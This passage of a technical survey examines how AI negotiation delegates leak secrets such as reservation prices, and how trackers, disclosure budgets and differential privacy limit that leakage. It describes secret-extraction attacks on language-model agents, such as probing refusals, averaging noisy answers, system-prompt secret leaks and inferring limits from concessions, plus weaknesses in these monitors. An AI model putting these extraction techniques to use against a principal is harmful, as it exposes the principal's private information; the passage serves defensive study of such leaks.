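If the reply fits the true secret no better than the decoys, its share is 1/17 and the leakage is 0. A share of 2/17 gives 1 bit, and a share of 1 gives about 4.09 bits, the most that NIMBUS can record for a single turn. The formula is again the log of the ratio of posterior to prior, with 17 equally likely candidates and the network's scores in place of true likelihoods. NIMBUS adds up the leakage across turns. When the total reaches 90% of a set budget, it removes the most revealing parts of a reply, and at 100% it blocks the reply.

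Chauhan and Revankar tested NIMBUS on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a small part of a secret. With a budget of 10 bits, NIMBUS caught 90% of the attacks, typically around turn 9, and made no false blocks. Llama Guard, which checked each turn separately, caught 12%. A search for the secret's exact text caught none. The researchers describe the result as preliminary because they wrote the attacks themselves and tested only 50 conversations, which gives NIMBUS's detection rate a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%.

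Most of the attacks that NIMBUS missed came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the budget. Even a reply that contains an entire password adds no more than the ceiling of 4.09 bits to the total, so NIMBUS alone would let it through at the start of a conversation. Chauhan and Revankar leave such cases to other parts of their system, including one that plants fake passwords and watches for them in the output. Like AWS's PII filter, the system doesn't check tool calls.

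Chauhan and Revankar claim no hard guarantee, because the network's estimate is a lower bound. When the total is 6 bits, the counterpart might have learned 6 bits or 12. NIMBUS therefore errs on the side of releasing too much, unlike Mardziel and colleagues' boxes, which err on the side of refusing too much. Chauhan and Revankar write that a version with a guarantee would need a cautious upper estimate or a separate, verified way of controlling where information flows. Asif and Amiri use a related learned estimator because the exact calculation is intractable for a language model's outputs, and their estimator also approaches the true value from below.

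NIMBUS would need considerable changes to protect a price. A long random password contains far more than 10 bits, so a 10-bit budget can stop an attack while most of the password is still unknown. The laptop's minimum price contains only 4 bits, so the buyer could learn all of it using less than half the budget. The rule that no price may have a probability above 1/4 allows only 2 bits, so the network would have to be accurate to a fraction of a bit on replies as subtle as "a bit tight". Chauhan and Revankar did not test it on anything like that.

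### Running the tracker and protecting its records

A tracker should rarely be too slow for a negotiation with a person. The version of Chauhan and Revankar's system that works with closed models, which includes NIMBUS, added about 14 milliseconds per turn. Methods such as BRANCH, which ask a language model several questions about every draft, take longer, but a buyer who writes every few minutes would hardly notice a delay of several seconds. The delay might matter when two AI agents exchange hundreds of offers.

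The tracker's records are worth stealing. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), which studies agents with long-term memory, points out that an agent's record of its user can leak when the agent deals with outside services or when someone breaks in.

Some parts of a tracker's record are more dangerous than others. In the exact algorithm, the decision to block doesn't depend on the true secret, so the software that makes it never needs to hold the secret. If the prior is right, one buyer's probability table contains only what that buyer could already work out. But another buyer who got hold of the table would learn, without asking any questions, that the minimum lies between $480 and $540. NIMBUS is riskier because its network needs access to the true secret to compare every reply with it.

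These tables are therefore safer outside the delegate's prompt, because a persuasive buyer might get the delegate to repeat what the prompt contains. Deleting them when a conversation ends would limit the damage from a theft, but the tracker would then have no record of returning buyers. NIMBUS already lacks such a record, so an attacker can get a fresh budget by starting a new conversation.

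## Can a disclosure budget or a fixed answer replace that calculation?

A filter can also limit what a counterpart learns without estimating what it believes. It can deduct from a disclosure budget for each reply, based on how many replies were possible, and stop answering when the budget runs out. Or it can blur the secret once and derive every later reply from the blurred version. Both limits hold whatever the counterpart knew beforehand. But a budget protects principals only on average, and blurring a reservation price can lose the principal a sale.

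### Counting the possible replies

*Trident* (2026) has the clearest rule for such a budget, although its purpose is different. Trident protects an agent from instructions that an attacker hides in emails or web pages. The model that plans the agent's actions never reads such text. Instead, it puts questions with a fixed set of possible answers to a second model, and a monitor charges for each answer before passing it on. The charge is at least

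log₂(number of possible answers)

Asking whether an email contains an invoice therefore uses 1 bit of the budget, and asking which of three known vendors sent it uses about 1.58 bits. If a question would use more bits than remain, the monitor doesn't ask it and returns a fixed notice instead.

With a budget of *B* bits, the answers that count against it can form at most 2^*B* different sequences. A question with *d* possible answers uses at least log₂ *d* bits, so after any one answer the remaining budget allows at most 2^*B* ÷ *d* sequences. All *d* answers together therefore allow at most 2^*B*. This means an attacker who controls the emails can steer the agent into at most 2^*B* courses of action. A computer has checked the proof.

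The same count limits what a buyer can learn from a seller's delegate. Here the secret determines the answers, as the attacker's text does in Trident. Suppose the laptop seller's delegate has a budget of 2 bits and the buyer asks yes-or-no questions. The delegate can answer two of them, so any plan of questions has at most four possible transcripts. If the buyer then makes one guess at the minimum for each transcript, those guesses can be right for at most four of the 16 possible minimums. Averaged over all 16, the buyer's chance of guessing right is at most 4/16.

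This argument does not require a prior. The buyer who knows that the minimum is one of eight prices starts with a 1/8 chance of guessing it and can raise that to at most 4/8. In general, *B* bits can multiply the average chance of a correct guess by at most 2^*B*. The same buyer broke the belief tracker's rule that no price may have a probability above 1/4. The budget's guarantee is weaker, but it holds even for a buyer the developer didn't anticipate.

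The monitor has to set each deduction from the budget before it looks at the answer. If it deducted more for a "yes" than for a "no", the remaining budget would reveal which one the delegate intended to give. For the same reason, the notice that the budget has run out must depend only on what the buyer has already heard. If earlier replies already determine the answer, the monitor deducts nothing, because only one answer is possible and log₂ 1 is 0. Once the delegate has said that the minimum is at least $520, it can keep refusing $480 without using any more of the budget.

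### The unlucky seller

The questions "Is the minimum under $560?" and "Is it exactly $540?" each use 1 bit of the seller's 2-bit budget, because each has two possible answers. Each also raises the buyer's average chance of guessing the minimum from 1/16 to 2/16. But the first question always leaves eight possible prices, while the second leaves 15 for most sellers and only one for a seller whose minimum is $540. That seller reveals her exact minimum after using half her budget.

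For most sellers, the budget deducts more for that question than the buyer learns from it. If the buyer asks about $400 and then $420, and the answer is "no" both times, the two answers give the buyer 0.19 bits of information but reduce the budget by 2 bits.

A developer could protect every seller by counting the bits in each question's least likely answer instead. A "yes" to the question about $540 has a probability of 1/16, so the question would count as log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and a filter with a 2-bit budget would block it. A question with two equally likely answers would still count as 1 bit. With a budget of *B* bits, no price's probability could rise by more than a factor of 2^*B* for any seller. But the filter would need to know how likely the buyer thinks each answer is, so it would still need the prior and most of the calculation that the budget was supposed to avoid.

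### What an ordinary message costs

Counting works only if the list of possible replies is short. Trident keeps free text sealed, so the planning model can pass it along but never read it. A delegate can't seal its messages this way, since the buyer reads everything it sends. If the delegate could phrase a refusal in 1,000 ways and its choice might depend on the minimum, that one message would use about 10 bits of the budget.

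A developer could avoid this by splitting the delegate in two. One part knows the minimum and picks an entry from a short menu, such as "accept" or "refuse". Another part, which never sees the minimum, turns the choice into a polite sentence, so the wording adds nothing to what counts against the disclosure budget. The timing of each reply would also have to be independent of the minimum. Trident assumes its planning model can't see how long anything takes, but a buyer can easily notice a pause.

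Choosing from even a short menu of replies can use more bits than a 4-bit secret contains. A delegate that can accept, refuse or counter with one of 16 prices has 18 possible replies, so each choice uses 4.17 bits of the budget. A delegate that can only accept or refuse uses 1 bit for each offer whose outcome isn't already settled, so a 2-bit budget covers two such offers. Suppose the buyer has used up that budget by asking about $400 and $420, and then offers $650. Some sellers who would have given the same earlier replies would refuse $650, so accepting it would use another bit. The delegate has to send the fixed notice instead and forgo $110 of surplus. A buyer could also use up the budget on purpose.

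An agent's normal work uses far more bits than it takes to reveal a price. In *Trident*'s tests on 45 office and banking tasks, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and another 5 to 10 for signals such as whether an action had succeeded. *Trident* suggests setting the limits high enough to cover 95% of successful ordinary runs. Depending on the model, that gave 39 to 88 bits for answers alone. A limit of 39 bits allows about 550 billion sequences, so it would not stop an agent from revealing a secret with 16 possible values, which takes only 4 bits.

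In the main experiments, the budgets were set too high to stop anything, so the protection came from Trident's other defences. The researchers then used the recorded runs to estimate the effect of capping each budget at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, the agent would have completed 49.0% of the attacked tasks instead of 54.2%, and the attackers' success rate would have dropped from 4.1% to 3.1% if the user approved every request. With three other models, the cap would have cut the attackers' success rate to between 0.5% and 1.8% and lowered task completion by 8 to 15 percentage points.

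These results are about attackers who try to control the agent, and Trident's guarantee doesn't cover confidentiality. For example, the paper notes that an agent that accepts a meeting invitation tells the sender when its user is free. The paper suggests metering such disclosures in bits, with a separate budget for each recipient, but leaves this to future work.

### A price list for facts

In *PLANTWIN*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a disclosure budget that protects secrets. Their system, PlanTwin, lets a cloud model plan work on private files without reading them. It sends the model a short description of each file, with fields such as the file's type, its role in the project and how sensitive it is. Each field has a fixed value, which PlanTwin adds to the file's total the first time it discloses that field. When the total would pass the file's limit, PlanTwin withholds further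 fields.

The aim is to keep each file indistinguishable from others. Yu and colleagues state a bound on how fast that group can shrink:

files still possible ≥ files possible at the start × e^(−total cost)

The bound requires the costs to be calibrated. If a field can take *b* different values among the files still possible, it must cost at least ln *b*, the natural logarithm of *b*. (One unit of cost is then about 1.44 bits.) PlanTwin's default costs don't meet this condition when all the values of a field occur:

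| Field | Possible values | Default cost | Cost the bound requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of file | 6 | 0.5 | 1.79 |
| How recent it is | 3 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Sensitivity | 3 | 1.0 | 1.10 |

Correct costs would not be enough, because the proof wrongly assumes that revealing a field with *b* values always leaves at least 1/*b* of the candidates. This is true when the values split the candidates evenly, but not for the question about exactly $540. That question has two possible answers, so the bound implies that at least eight of the 16 prices will remain, but a "yes" leaves only one. An average version of the bound does hold. A total cost of *c* allows at most e^*c* different descriptions, which limits the average chance of a correct match in the same way as Trident's count.

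Yu and colleagues tested how often an attacker could use a file's description to pick it out from 15 known candidates. Random guessing worked 6.6% of the time. Knowing the file's type raised this to 33.5%, adding its role raised it to 78.6%, and four fields together raised it to 94.1%. With 30 candidates, an attacker who knew the four fields still identified the file more than 88% of the time.

The attacker in this test faced no budget, so the result shows why a limit might be needed but not how well one works. It does show that the default cost of 0.5 is too low for disclosing the type. If that cost were accurate, at least nine of the 15 files would remain possible, and the attacker would be right at most 11% of the time. The measured rate was three times that. At the calibrated cost of 1.79, the average version of the bound would allow 40%, which fits the result.

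A budget on fields can leave performance mostly intact when a task needs only a few of them. Yu and colleagues scored plans from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the expected steps. Plans scored 0.513 with a quarter of the default budget, and 0.801 with either three-quarters or all of it. When 58 tasks in a row drew on the same budgets, the average score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. Scores on coding tasks fell much more, from 0.753 to 0.520, because those tasks kept returning to the same files. Haggling resembles the coding tasks, since nearly every message returns to the price.

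PlanTwin's approach is better suited to a seller's identity. Her first name, neighbourhood and employer are separate fields, and a delegate can usually sell a laptop without disclosing all three. The developer would still have to watch for fields that reveal much more than the others, because the name of a very small employer could be enough to identify her.

### Charging for a rise in risk

A disclosure budget that deducts a fixed amount for each disclosure doesn't account for how facts combine. In the brother and sister case, the remark about the brother's deadline is harmless until the delegate adds that the two deadlines differ. A budget could account for that combination if each deduction depended on the earlier messages.

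In *MNC* (Minimum-Necessary Communication), Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that works this way. For each message, the application supplies a short list of candidates, which might range from a full explanation to a bare result. The system removes any candidate that doesn't contain enough information for the recipient's task and sends the least risky of the rest. A delegate that refuses $500 would send a plain "no" without adding that the seller can't go below $520.

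The history-aware version, MNC-L, estimates how much the whole conversation would reveal with the new message and without it:

charge = estimated risk with the new message − estimated risk before it

If the risk falls, the charge is zero and the budget is not refilled. MNC-L rejects a candidate if its charge exceeds the per-message limit or would take the total over the budget. Suppose the risk is the chance that a buyer correctly guesses whether the seller must sell this week. The remark about the brother leaves the risk at 0.5, so the charge is 0. The second remark raises the risk to 1, so the charge is 0.5, and a limit below 0.5 would block it.

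That depends on the risk estimate being right. Xu and colleagues allow it to come from hand-written rules or a trained model. They adjusted the estimates and chose the limits on one set of scenarios, then froze both before testing on others. The budget therefore has no fixed meaning in bits, and errors in the estimator carry over to it. If the estimator misses that two remarks combine to reveal a secret, the secret gets out without using any of the budget. Chauhan and Revankar's NIMBUS, which also adds up learned estimates, has the same weakness. MNC-L still models what the counterpart can infer, but it uses an estimate tuned on examples instead of an explicit prior.

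Xu and colleagues tested the system on 200 of the *MAGPIE* negotiation scenarios with each of three small open models. They measured leakage as the extra accuracy that the best of five attackers gained from the agents' internal messages, compared with seeing only the final result. With unrestricted messages, leakage was 32.6 percentage points. Choosing the least risky candidate, without any history, cut this to 3.5 points, and the agents completed 56.7% of tasks. Adding the history-aware budget cut leakage to 2.6 points but lowered task completion to 47.3%.

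So nearly all of the improvement came from making the messages short. A simpler method that sent only a bare result also reduced leakage to 3.5 points. The budget reduced leakage by less than one further point and lowered task completion by more than nine points.

A separate experiment varied the total budget. In these runs, the system also handed 4% to 18% of tasks to a trusted intermediary, so the results aren't exactly comparable to those above.

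| Total budget | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 |

Xu and colleagues picked 0.5 as the balanced setting, where leakage was the same as in the version with no history. A budget might be useful against a counterpart that probes for one secret over many turns, as in Das and colleagues' audits, but the attackers in this test only read what the agents wrote.

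### Answering once

Blurring instead lets the delegate keep answering. To stop the averaging attack, Anshumaan and colleagues built RootGuard, which adds noise to each private value once, stores the noisy value and computes every later answer from it.

The guarantee comes from metric differential privacy, a version of differential privacy that hides small differences between values better than large ones. If *x* and *x′* are two possible secrets at a distance *d* from each other, then every possible noisy answer must satisfy

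probability of the answer given *x* ≤ e^(ε*d*) × probability of the answer given *x′*

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. If each $20 step in the laptop's minimum price counts as a distance of 1 and ε is 0.1, any noisy answer is at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely when the minimum is $540 as when it is $560. For $400 and $700, which are 15 steps apart, the factor is about 4.5. By Bayes' rule, the answer can change the buyer's odds between two prices by at most the factor for that pair, whatever the odds were before. This limit protects every seller, while Trident's count protects only the average one.

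If each answer gets fresh noise, the protection weakens with every answer. When two answers have independent noise, their probabilities multiply, and so do the factors. After *q* answers, the limit is e^(*q*ε*d*). Sixteen answers about the laptop would raise the factor for neighbouring prices from 1.11 to about 5, and the factor for $400 and $700 from 4.5 to about 26 billion. The way ε adds up over repeated answers is called composition.

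Asking for a figure calculated from the secret can weaken protection more than repeating a question. Suppose a private value *x* lies between 1 and 100, and the attacker asks for 1/*x*. As *x* goes from 1 to 2, 1/*x* drops from 1 to 0.5, about half its range. Noise scaled to that range does little to hide whether *x* is 1 or 2. Anshumaan and colleagues calculate that one such answer can weaken the protection about a hundredfold.

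RootGuard avoids both problems. If the service asks for the same value again, it gets the same number. If it asks for a percentage or a ratio, RootGuard calculates that from the stored number and never uses the true one again. Anyone who had the stored number could do the same calculation, so they learn nothing new from the result. This is the post-processing theorem, and it applies to any function of the stored number, including ones the attacker designs. The total ε stays at the amount the first answer used, however many questions follow. It also doesn't rise if two buyers share their answers, provided that both received answers from the same stored number.

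Anshumaan and colleagues tested this with eight medical formulas and the records of 200 patients for each, taken from a US health survey. The attacker knew how the noise worked and looked for the most probable true value. When it concentrated on one value and every answer had fresh noise, its average error fell from 16.5% after one query to 5.9% after 16. The paper's introduction gives 21.8% and 6.2% instead. With a stored answer and the same amount of noise, the error stayed at 22.4%. Even after one query, the error was lower with fresh noise because the attacker received a second noisy copy of the value when the service did its actual work.

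An attacker that knew the population's averages and spread its queries over all the values cut its error from 10.2% to 3.2% when each answer had fresh noise. Its error stayed at 13.2% when answers were stored and reused.

Since repeating an answer uses none of the budget, RootGuard can put a budget meant for many answers into one more accurate answer. In one comparison with the same nominal budget, the error in the final medical score was 7.8%, against 20.3% when each answer got fresh noise. The patient ended up in the wrong risk category less than half as often. The results were almost the same over 21,600 sessions in which a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, handled the conversations. All of this assumes that the software has correctly identified every private value in advance.

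### A blurred reservation price

A patient wants the medical service to receive a figure close to the truth because the diagnosis depends on it, while a laptop seller doesn't want to give the buyer an accurate minimum. But her delegate needs some figure to decide what to accept. To use RootGuard's method, the delegate would have to treat the stored, blurred price as its working minimum and base every answer and decision on it.

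The bell-curve noise used earlier makes the working minimum too low about 40% of the time and too high just as often. A delegate with a working minimum of $500 would accept an offer of $500, which is $40 below the seller's real minimum of $540. A delegate with a working minimum of $600 would turn down $580 and lose her a surplus of $40. If the buyer asked whether she would take $580, that delegate would also falsely say no.

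If the delegate looked up the true minimum before accepting an offer, its decision would no longer depend only on the stored figure, and the guarantee would be lost. For example, a buyer who was told that $500 was acceptable and then had a $500 offer refused would learn that the true minimum is higher.

Changing the noise does not remove the conflict. Suppose a delegate satisfies metric differential privacy and never accepts less than its true minimum. If that minimum were $700, its chance of accepting $580 would be zero. Under the definition, its chance of accepting $580 with a minimum of $540 is at most some factor times that chance, so it is also zero. By the same reasoning, the delegate could never accept anything below $700, the highest price on the list, whatever its true minimum. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026), which adds noise to the offers themselves,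 uses a looser definition that allows a small probability of failure.

A seller can get much of the benefit by rounding up instead of adding noise. She could divide the 16 prices into four bands, $400 to $460, $480 to $540, $560 to $620 and $640 to $700, and give her delegate the top price in the band that contains her minimum. If she would take $500, she would give the delegate a limit of $540. The delegate could then truthfully say that it has no authority to go below $540, and it would never sell at a loss.

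However many questions the buyer asked, the delegate's replies could reveal only the band, because the delegate would have no more information than that. There are four bands, so the delegate could keep answering without ever exceeding a budget of 2 bits. If all 16 prices are equally likely, knowing the band leaves four equally likely prices. The buyer who knows about the series of eight prices would still narrow the second band to $500 and $540.

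On average, the delegate's limit would be $30 above the seller's true minimum, and the seller would lose any buyer whose best offer fell between the two. The larger problem is that the buyer can still find the limit by asking enough questions. Once the buyer knows that the delegate will accept $540, the buyer has no reason to offer more. A seller with a minimum of $500 then gets a surplus of $40, and one with a minimum of $540 gets nothing. Rounding hides the seller's true minimum, but the buyer only needs to know the delegate's limit. To keep that limit secret too, the delegate has to restrict how many of the buyer's questions it answers.

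## What leaks through refusals, offers and other behaviour?

A buyer can try to infer why a delegate refused a question, used a warmer phrase than usual or cut its price by $40. A tracker that updates its estimate only after an answer misses these clues, so its record may still list many possible prices when the buyer already knows the right one.

### Refusals that confirm the secret

Suppose the laptop seller's delegate has disclosed that she would accept less than $560, which leaves eight possible minimum prices, from $400 to $540. The buyer asks whether she would accept $400. A "yes" would prove that her minimum is $400, while a "no" would leave seven possible prices. If the filter looks up the true answer and must keep each price's probability at or below 1/4, it will block a "yes" and release a "no".

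A buyer who knows how the filter works can then read a refusal as a "yes", because only a seller with a minimum of $400 would trigger it. The buyer learns just as much as without the filter. A tracker that ignores refusals would still give each of eight prices a probability of 1/8.

Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give a similar example from databases. Someone learns that three private numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. If the largest were 8, the database could answer without revealing which of the three it was. It would refuse only if the largest were 5, because all three would then have to be 5, so the refusal itself reveals the numbers. A purchasing delegate could make the same mistake by telling a supplier the average of the three prices it pays now, then refusing to name the highest.

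A filter can avoid leaking information through its refusals by deciding whether to answer without looking at the true answer. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed this in 2005 as simulatable auditing. The filter uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, so the questioner can predict every refusal and learns nothing from it. In a doctoral thesis, Kenthapadi (2006) showed that some earlier designs let attackers compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database. The belief tracker described earlier follows this rule, since it checks every reply that could still be true.

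This rule also blocks many harmless answers. With eight prices left, the buyer can't already answer seven questions of the form "Would she take this much?" The filter can answer only the one about $460, which splits the prices four and four. It has to refuse the other six, although the true answers to those would, on average, have been harmless for three-quarters of the possible sellers.

A filter can refuse less often if it works out what each refusal reveals. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes doing this for databases and using the result in every later decision. Another of Shmatikov's examples shows why later decisions need to account for earlier refusals. Two numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the database refuses to give their sum because the answer would reveal both to within about 1. The refusal shows that both are near 0 or both are near 100. If the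 database then discloses that the second number and a third add up to 50, the first two must be near 0 and the third near 50. A database that had kept a record of its refusal would have detected this leak before disclosing the second sum.

For the question about $400, the laptop filter could always refuse when the answer is "yes" and refuse at random, with probability 3/7, when it is "no". After a refusal, the probability that the minimum is $400 would be

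(1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 7/8 × 3/7) = 1/4

which is just within the limit. More than half of the harmless answers would get through. But the filter would have to give the same response if the buyer asked again, or a second try might produce the "no". It would also need the right prior, which a simulatable rule needs too.

### Refusals that the model writes itself

Language models also decline requests on their own, before any filter sees the draft. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave models a random code to protect. They sent three of the models a harmless request, with and without a fragment of the code in it. Two of the three never refused the plain version but often refused the one with the fragment. A refusal could therefore confirm that part of a guess was right. Serpa and colleagues made only 20 attempts per condition and left a thorough study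 of the pattern for later.

Hiding the secret from the filter doesn't solve this problem, because the model still has access to the secret and its refusals can depend on it. The tracker would have to treat the model's refusal as one more reply and estimate how likely the model was to refuse under each possible secret. Alternatively, the developer could withhold the secret from the model that writes the messages.

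Refusals need checking too. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 attempts to get a model to disclose a protected value that it had already read. The value appeared in 52 of the final answers, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted it. A per-message check could catch these leaks if the developer hasn't exempted refusals from it.

### Choosing between harmless messages

Suppose the delegate has two approved ways to turn down an offer, a plain "No, thank you" and one that adds an invitation to try again. Neither mentions the minimum. But if the delegate adds the invitation only when the offer is within $60 of the minimum, a buyer who notices the pattern can tell when to stop raising the price.

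Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows*, call this selection-channel leakage. They distinguish it from content-channel leakage, which comes from the facts a message contains. If *S* is the secret, *J* is the sender's choice among permitted messages, and *F* is the form the recipient sees, and if each choice has a recognisable form, then

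I(*S*; *F* | public information) = I(*S*; *J* | public information)

The form leaks exactly as much as the choice does. It leaks nothing only if the sender would have made each choice with the same probability whatever the secret was.

A filter that tries to minimise what each message leaks can cause this problem. Xu and colleagues built a selector that saw the secret and picked the permitted message that seemed to reveal least. They tested it on 900 synthetic cases from procurement, healthcare and human resources, with four possible secrets in each field. An attacker with only the public information guessed the secret correctly 26.1% of the time, and reading the selected messages raised this to 48.7%. When the researchers masked the case-specific words and made every message the same length, the messages' form alone still added 20.7 percentage points to the attacker's accuracy.

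No real filter would have the attacker's target as a label, so the experiment exaggerates what a practical selector would leak. Still, any system that ranks candidate messages by risk, as MNC does, could have the same weakness if its ranking depends on the secret.

Xu and colleagues' alternative, SICC, picks the form from the type of request and the recipient's permissions, then fills in only the facts that the recipient may have. If the message would lack something the recipient needs, SICC sends a fixed notice instead. They prove that under these rules, the recipient learns nothing about the secret beyond what the public information and the permitted facts reveal. With SICC, the form did not improve the attacker's accuracy. In another test, the attacker could ask follow-up questions for four rounds. It recovered the secret in 77% of cases when the sender only redacted its messages and in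 4% with SICC, no more often than it did using public information alone.

The wording can vary. A version of SICC that chose among three forms at random, before processing the case, also showed no measurable leakage from form. A laptop delegate could likewise vary its polite phrases, as long as its choice didn't depend on the minimum price.

### Themes and omissions in free text

A delegate that writes freely makes many such choices in every paragraph. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular secret word. No story contained its secret word, yet the second model picked correctly 79.3% of the time for stories by Llama 4 and 78.1% for those by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for chance.

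Instructing the models to avoid every related theme made most of them overcorrect. Told to hide the word "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws plates and speeds down a highway. The guesser picked the right story only 25.0% of the time for Opus, so a reader who reversed each of its choices would have been right 75% of the time. The stronger instruction made the exact word much harder to name. Given up to 20 free guesses, the models found it in 2 of 210 stories, compared with 45 of 210 under the ordinary instruction.

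Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Holtzman and West didn't test negotiations, and a price has less imagery attached to it than a word such as "lighthouse". A seller's deadline is more likely to leak than a price, since a delegate hiding a move at the end of the month might avoid every mention of dates. However, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's harmless output can carry information about a secret the model correctly refuses to state, even when that secret is a number.

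Short stock phrases would remove most of this channel, and so would the split design described earlier, in which the part of the delegate that writes the sentences never sees the minimum. The prices would still depend on the minimum.

### How a series of offers reveals the limit

In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Barkha Rani of Apple starts from a simple rule for making concessions:

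offer in round *t* = opening offer + (private limit − opening offer) × (*t*/*T*)^α

*T* is the number of rounds, and α sets the pace. When α is 1, every step is the same size, and in the last round the offer equals the limit.

Suppose the laptop seller's delegate follows this rule with α equal to 1, opens at $700, and has four rounds to reach its minimum of $540. It will ask $660, $620, $580 and finally $540. A buyer who knows the rule can work out the minimum from the first counter-offer. The $40 cut is a quarter of the way to the limit, so the whole distance is $160 and the minimum is $540. The delegate has disclosed all 4 bits of the secret with one ordinary counter-offer. A buyer who didn't know α would also need the next counter-offer.

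Most buyers won't know the rule, but they can learn the usual pattern from past negotiations. Against some models, they don't even need that history. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents bargained only by exchanging prices, and sellers running on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed their reservation prices early. Benchmarks can easily miss this kind of leak. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests personal agents in bargaining, doesn't score what an agent's concessions reveal, so it reports its total for the harm from disclosure as a lower bound.

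Rani's remedy is to add a random error to each offer, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation

σ_t = σ_max × (1 − *t*/*T*)^β

The errors are large in the early rounds and shrink towards the end, when the two sides are close to a deal. β controls how fast they shrink. The software then caps each offer so that the delegate never bids more than its principal can pay.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which the delegate was a buyer with a private budget between $2,000 and $8,000. Three kinds of machine-learning model estimated the budget from the offers. An estimate counted as right if it was within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is $300 if the scale covers the full range of budgets.

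| Observer | Right without noise | Right with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |

The noise cut the observers' accuracy by more than half, but they were still right three to four times as often as they would have been by always guessing the average budget, which is right about 10% of the time. Quadrupling the noise lowered their average accuracy only to 26.5%.

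The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. Buyers also got worse prices. The average price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the budget, which cut the buyer's surplus by about a sixth. The paper reports this as a small gain in "Nash surplus", from 0.890 to 0.908, because it defines that term as the final price divided by the private limit.

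### Does the guarantee hold?

Rani proves that the noisy offers satisfy a form of differential privacy. The proof assumes that the software caps offers at a publicly known ceiling. But in the experiments the software capped them at the private budget, so the proof doesn't cover the results in the table.

The difference matters most in the last round, where the rule sets the offer equal to the budget and the noise to zero. This would reveal the budget and make the privacy loss formula divide by zero, so Rani never let the noise fall below 0.05. But half of the random errors are positive, and the cap lowers each of those offers to exactly the private budget. If a negotiation reaches the last round, the final offer should equal the budget half the time and lie within the 0.05 tolerance about 84% of the time. An observer who took that offer as the budget would do much better than the models in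 the table. Those models may have scored lower because many negotiations ended earlier, or because they were trained on offers without noise.

Rani acknowledges that the cap can reveal the budget and recommends a public ceiling for real use. That change would fix the proof, but the noise could then push a bid above the principal's budget.

Even with a public ceiling, the guarantee would be very weak. Each round's privacy loss ε is the sensitivity, which Rani sets to 1, divided by the noise. With noise of at most 0.25 in each of the first two rounds and 0.05 in the last, the total is at least 4 + 4 + 20 = 28. The odds between two budgets could then change by a factor of e^28, which is more than a trillion. The usual formula for bell-curve noise gives an even larger total. Rani concedes that the total may be large and relies on the measured accuracy instead.

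That evidence depends on how good the observers were. Rani also tested a neural network that had adapted to the noisy offers, and it was 34.1% accurate, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary network. Rani takes this as a sign that the method works against an observer who knows about the noise. But the random forest, which had seen only offers without noise, reached 40.2%, so the adapted network wasn't the strongest observer in the study. A forest retrained on noisy offers might be more accurate than both.

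All of these observers were passive, whereas a real buyer can choose a bid to test a guess about the limit. Rani leaves that case to future work. The negotiations were synthetic, with offers generated by the concession rule, so they show that this rule leaks the limit and that noise helps to hide it, but not how much a language model's improvised offers would leak.

The noise also applies only to the prices. Rani's description of the threat includes the time between offers and the number of rounds, since a quick reply can suggest urgency. A developer could handle timing more simply by sending every reply after the same delay.

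### What a tracker has to count

A tracker needs to update its estimate after everything the counterpart can observe, including refusals, delays, wording, offers, acceptances and decisions to walk away. *Trident* does part of this by counting denied actions and failed queries against a separate budget. The correct update depends on how likely the delegate would have been to behave the same way if the secret had been different.

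How much a series of offers leaks depends on the rule behind them, which the transcript alone doesn't show. Suppose two delegates both ask $700, then $660, $620 and $580. The first follows Rani's rule without noise and has a minimum of $540. The second cuts its price by $40 each round whatever its minimum is, and stops before the price would fall below that minimum. A buyer who knows the first delegate's rule can work out the exact minimum after one cut, so the leakage is 4 bits. A buyer who knows the second delegate's rule learns from all three cuts only that the minimum is $580 or less. That leaves 10 of the 16 possible prices, so the leakage is 0.68 bits.

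*TERMS-Bench* varies its simulated negotiators in a similar way. Some set their prices mainly by their private limits, while others react mainly to the tested agent's latest move. If a delegate's concessions depend only on the buyer's visible moves, they reveal nothing new about its minimum price until that minimum prevents a further cut.

A filter that blocked every offer or acceptance that reveals something would also prevent the sale, because even accepting $580 shows that the seller's minimum is no higher. Like a refusal, silence when a counter-offer is due can reveal something.

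The developer can still choose a rule for making offers that reveals little more than the sale itself would. The fixed cuts of $40 reveal little until the delegate stops. If the buyer holds out, the delegate will go down to $540 but not to $500, so the buyer learns that the minimum is $520 or $540. To hide this, the seller could decide in advance that the delegate will make three cuts and refuse anything under $580. Every seller with a minimum of $580 or less would then look the same to the buyer, but a seller who would have accepted $540 would lose a buyer whose best offer is $560.

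## What does stricter tracking cost the negotiation?

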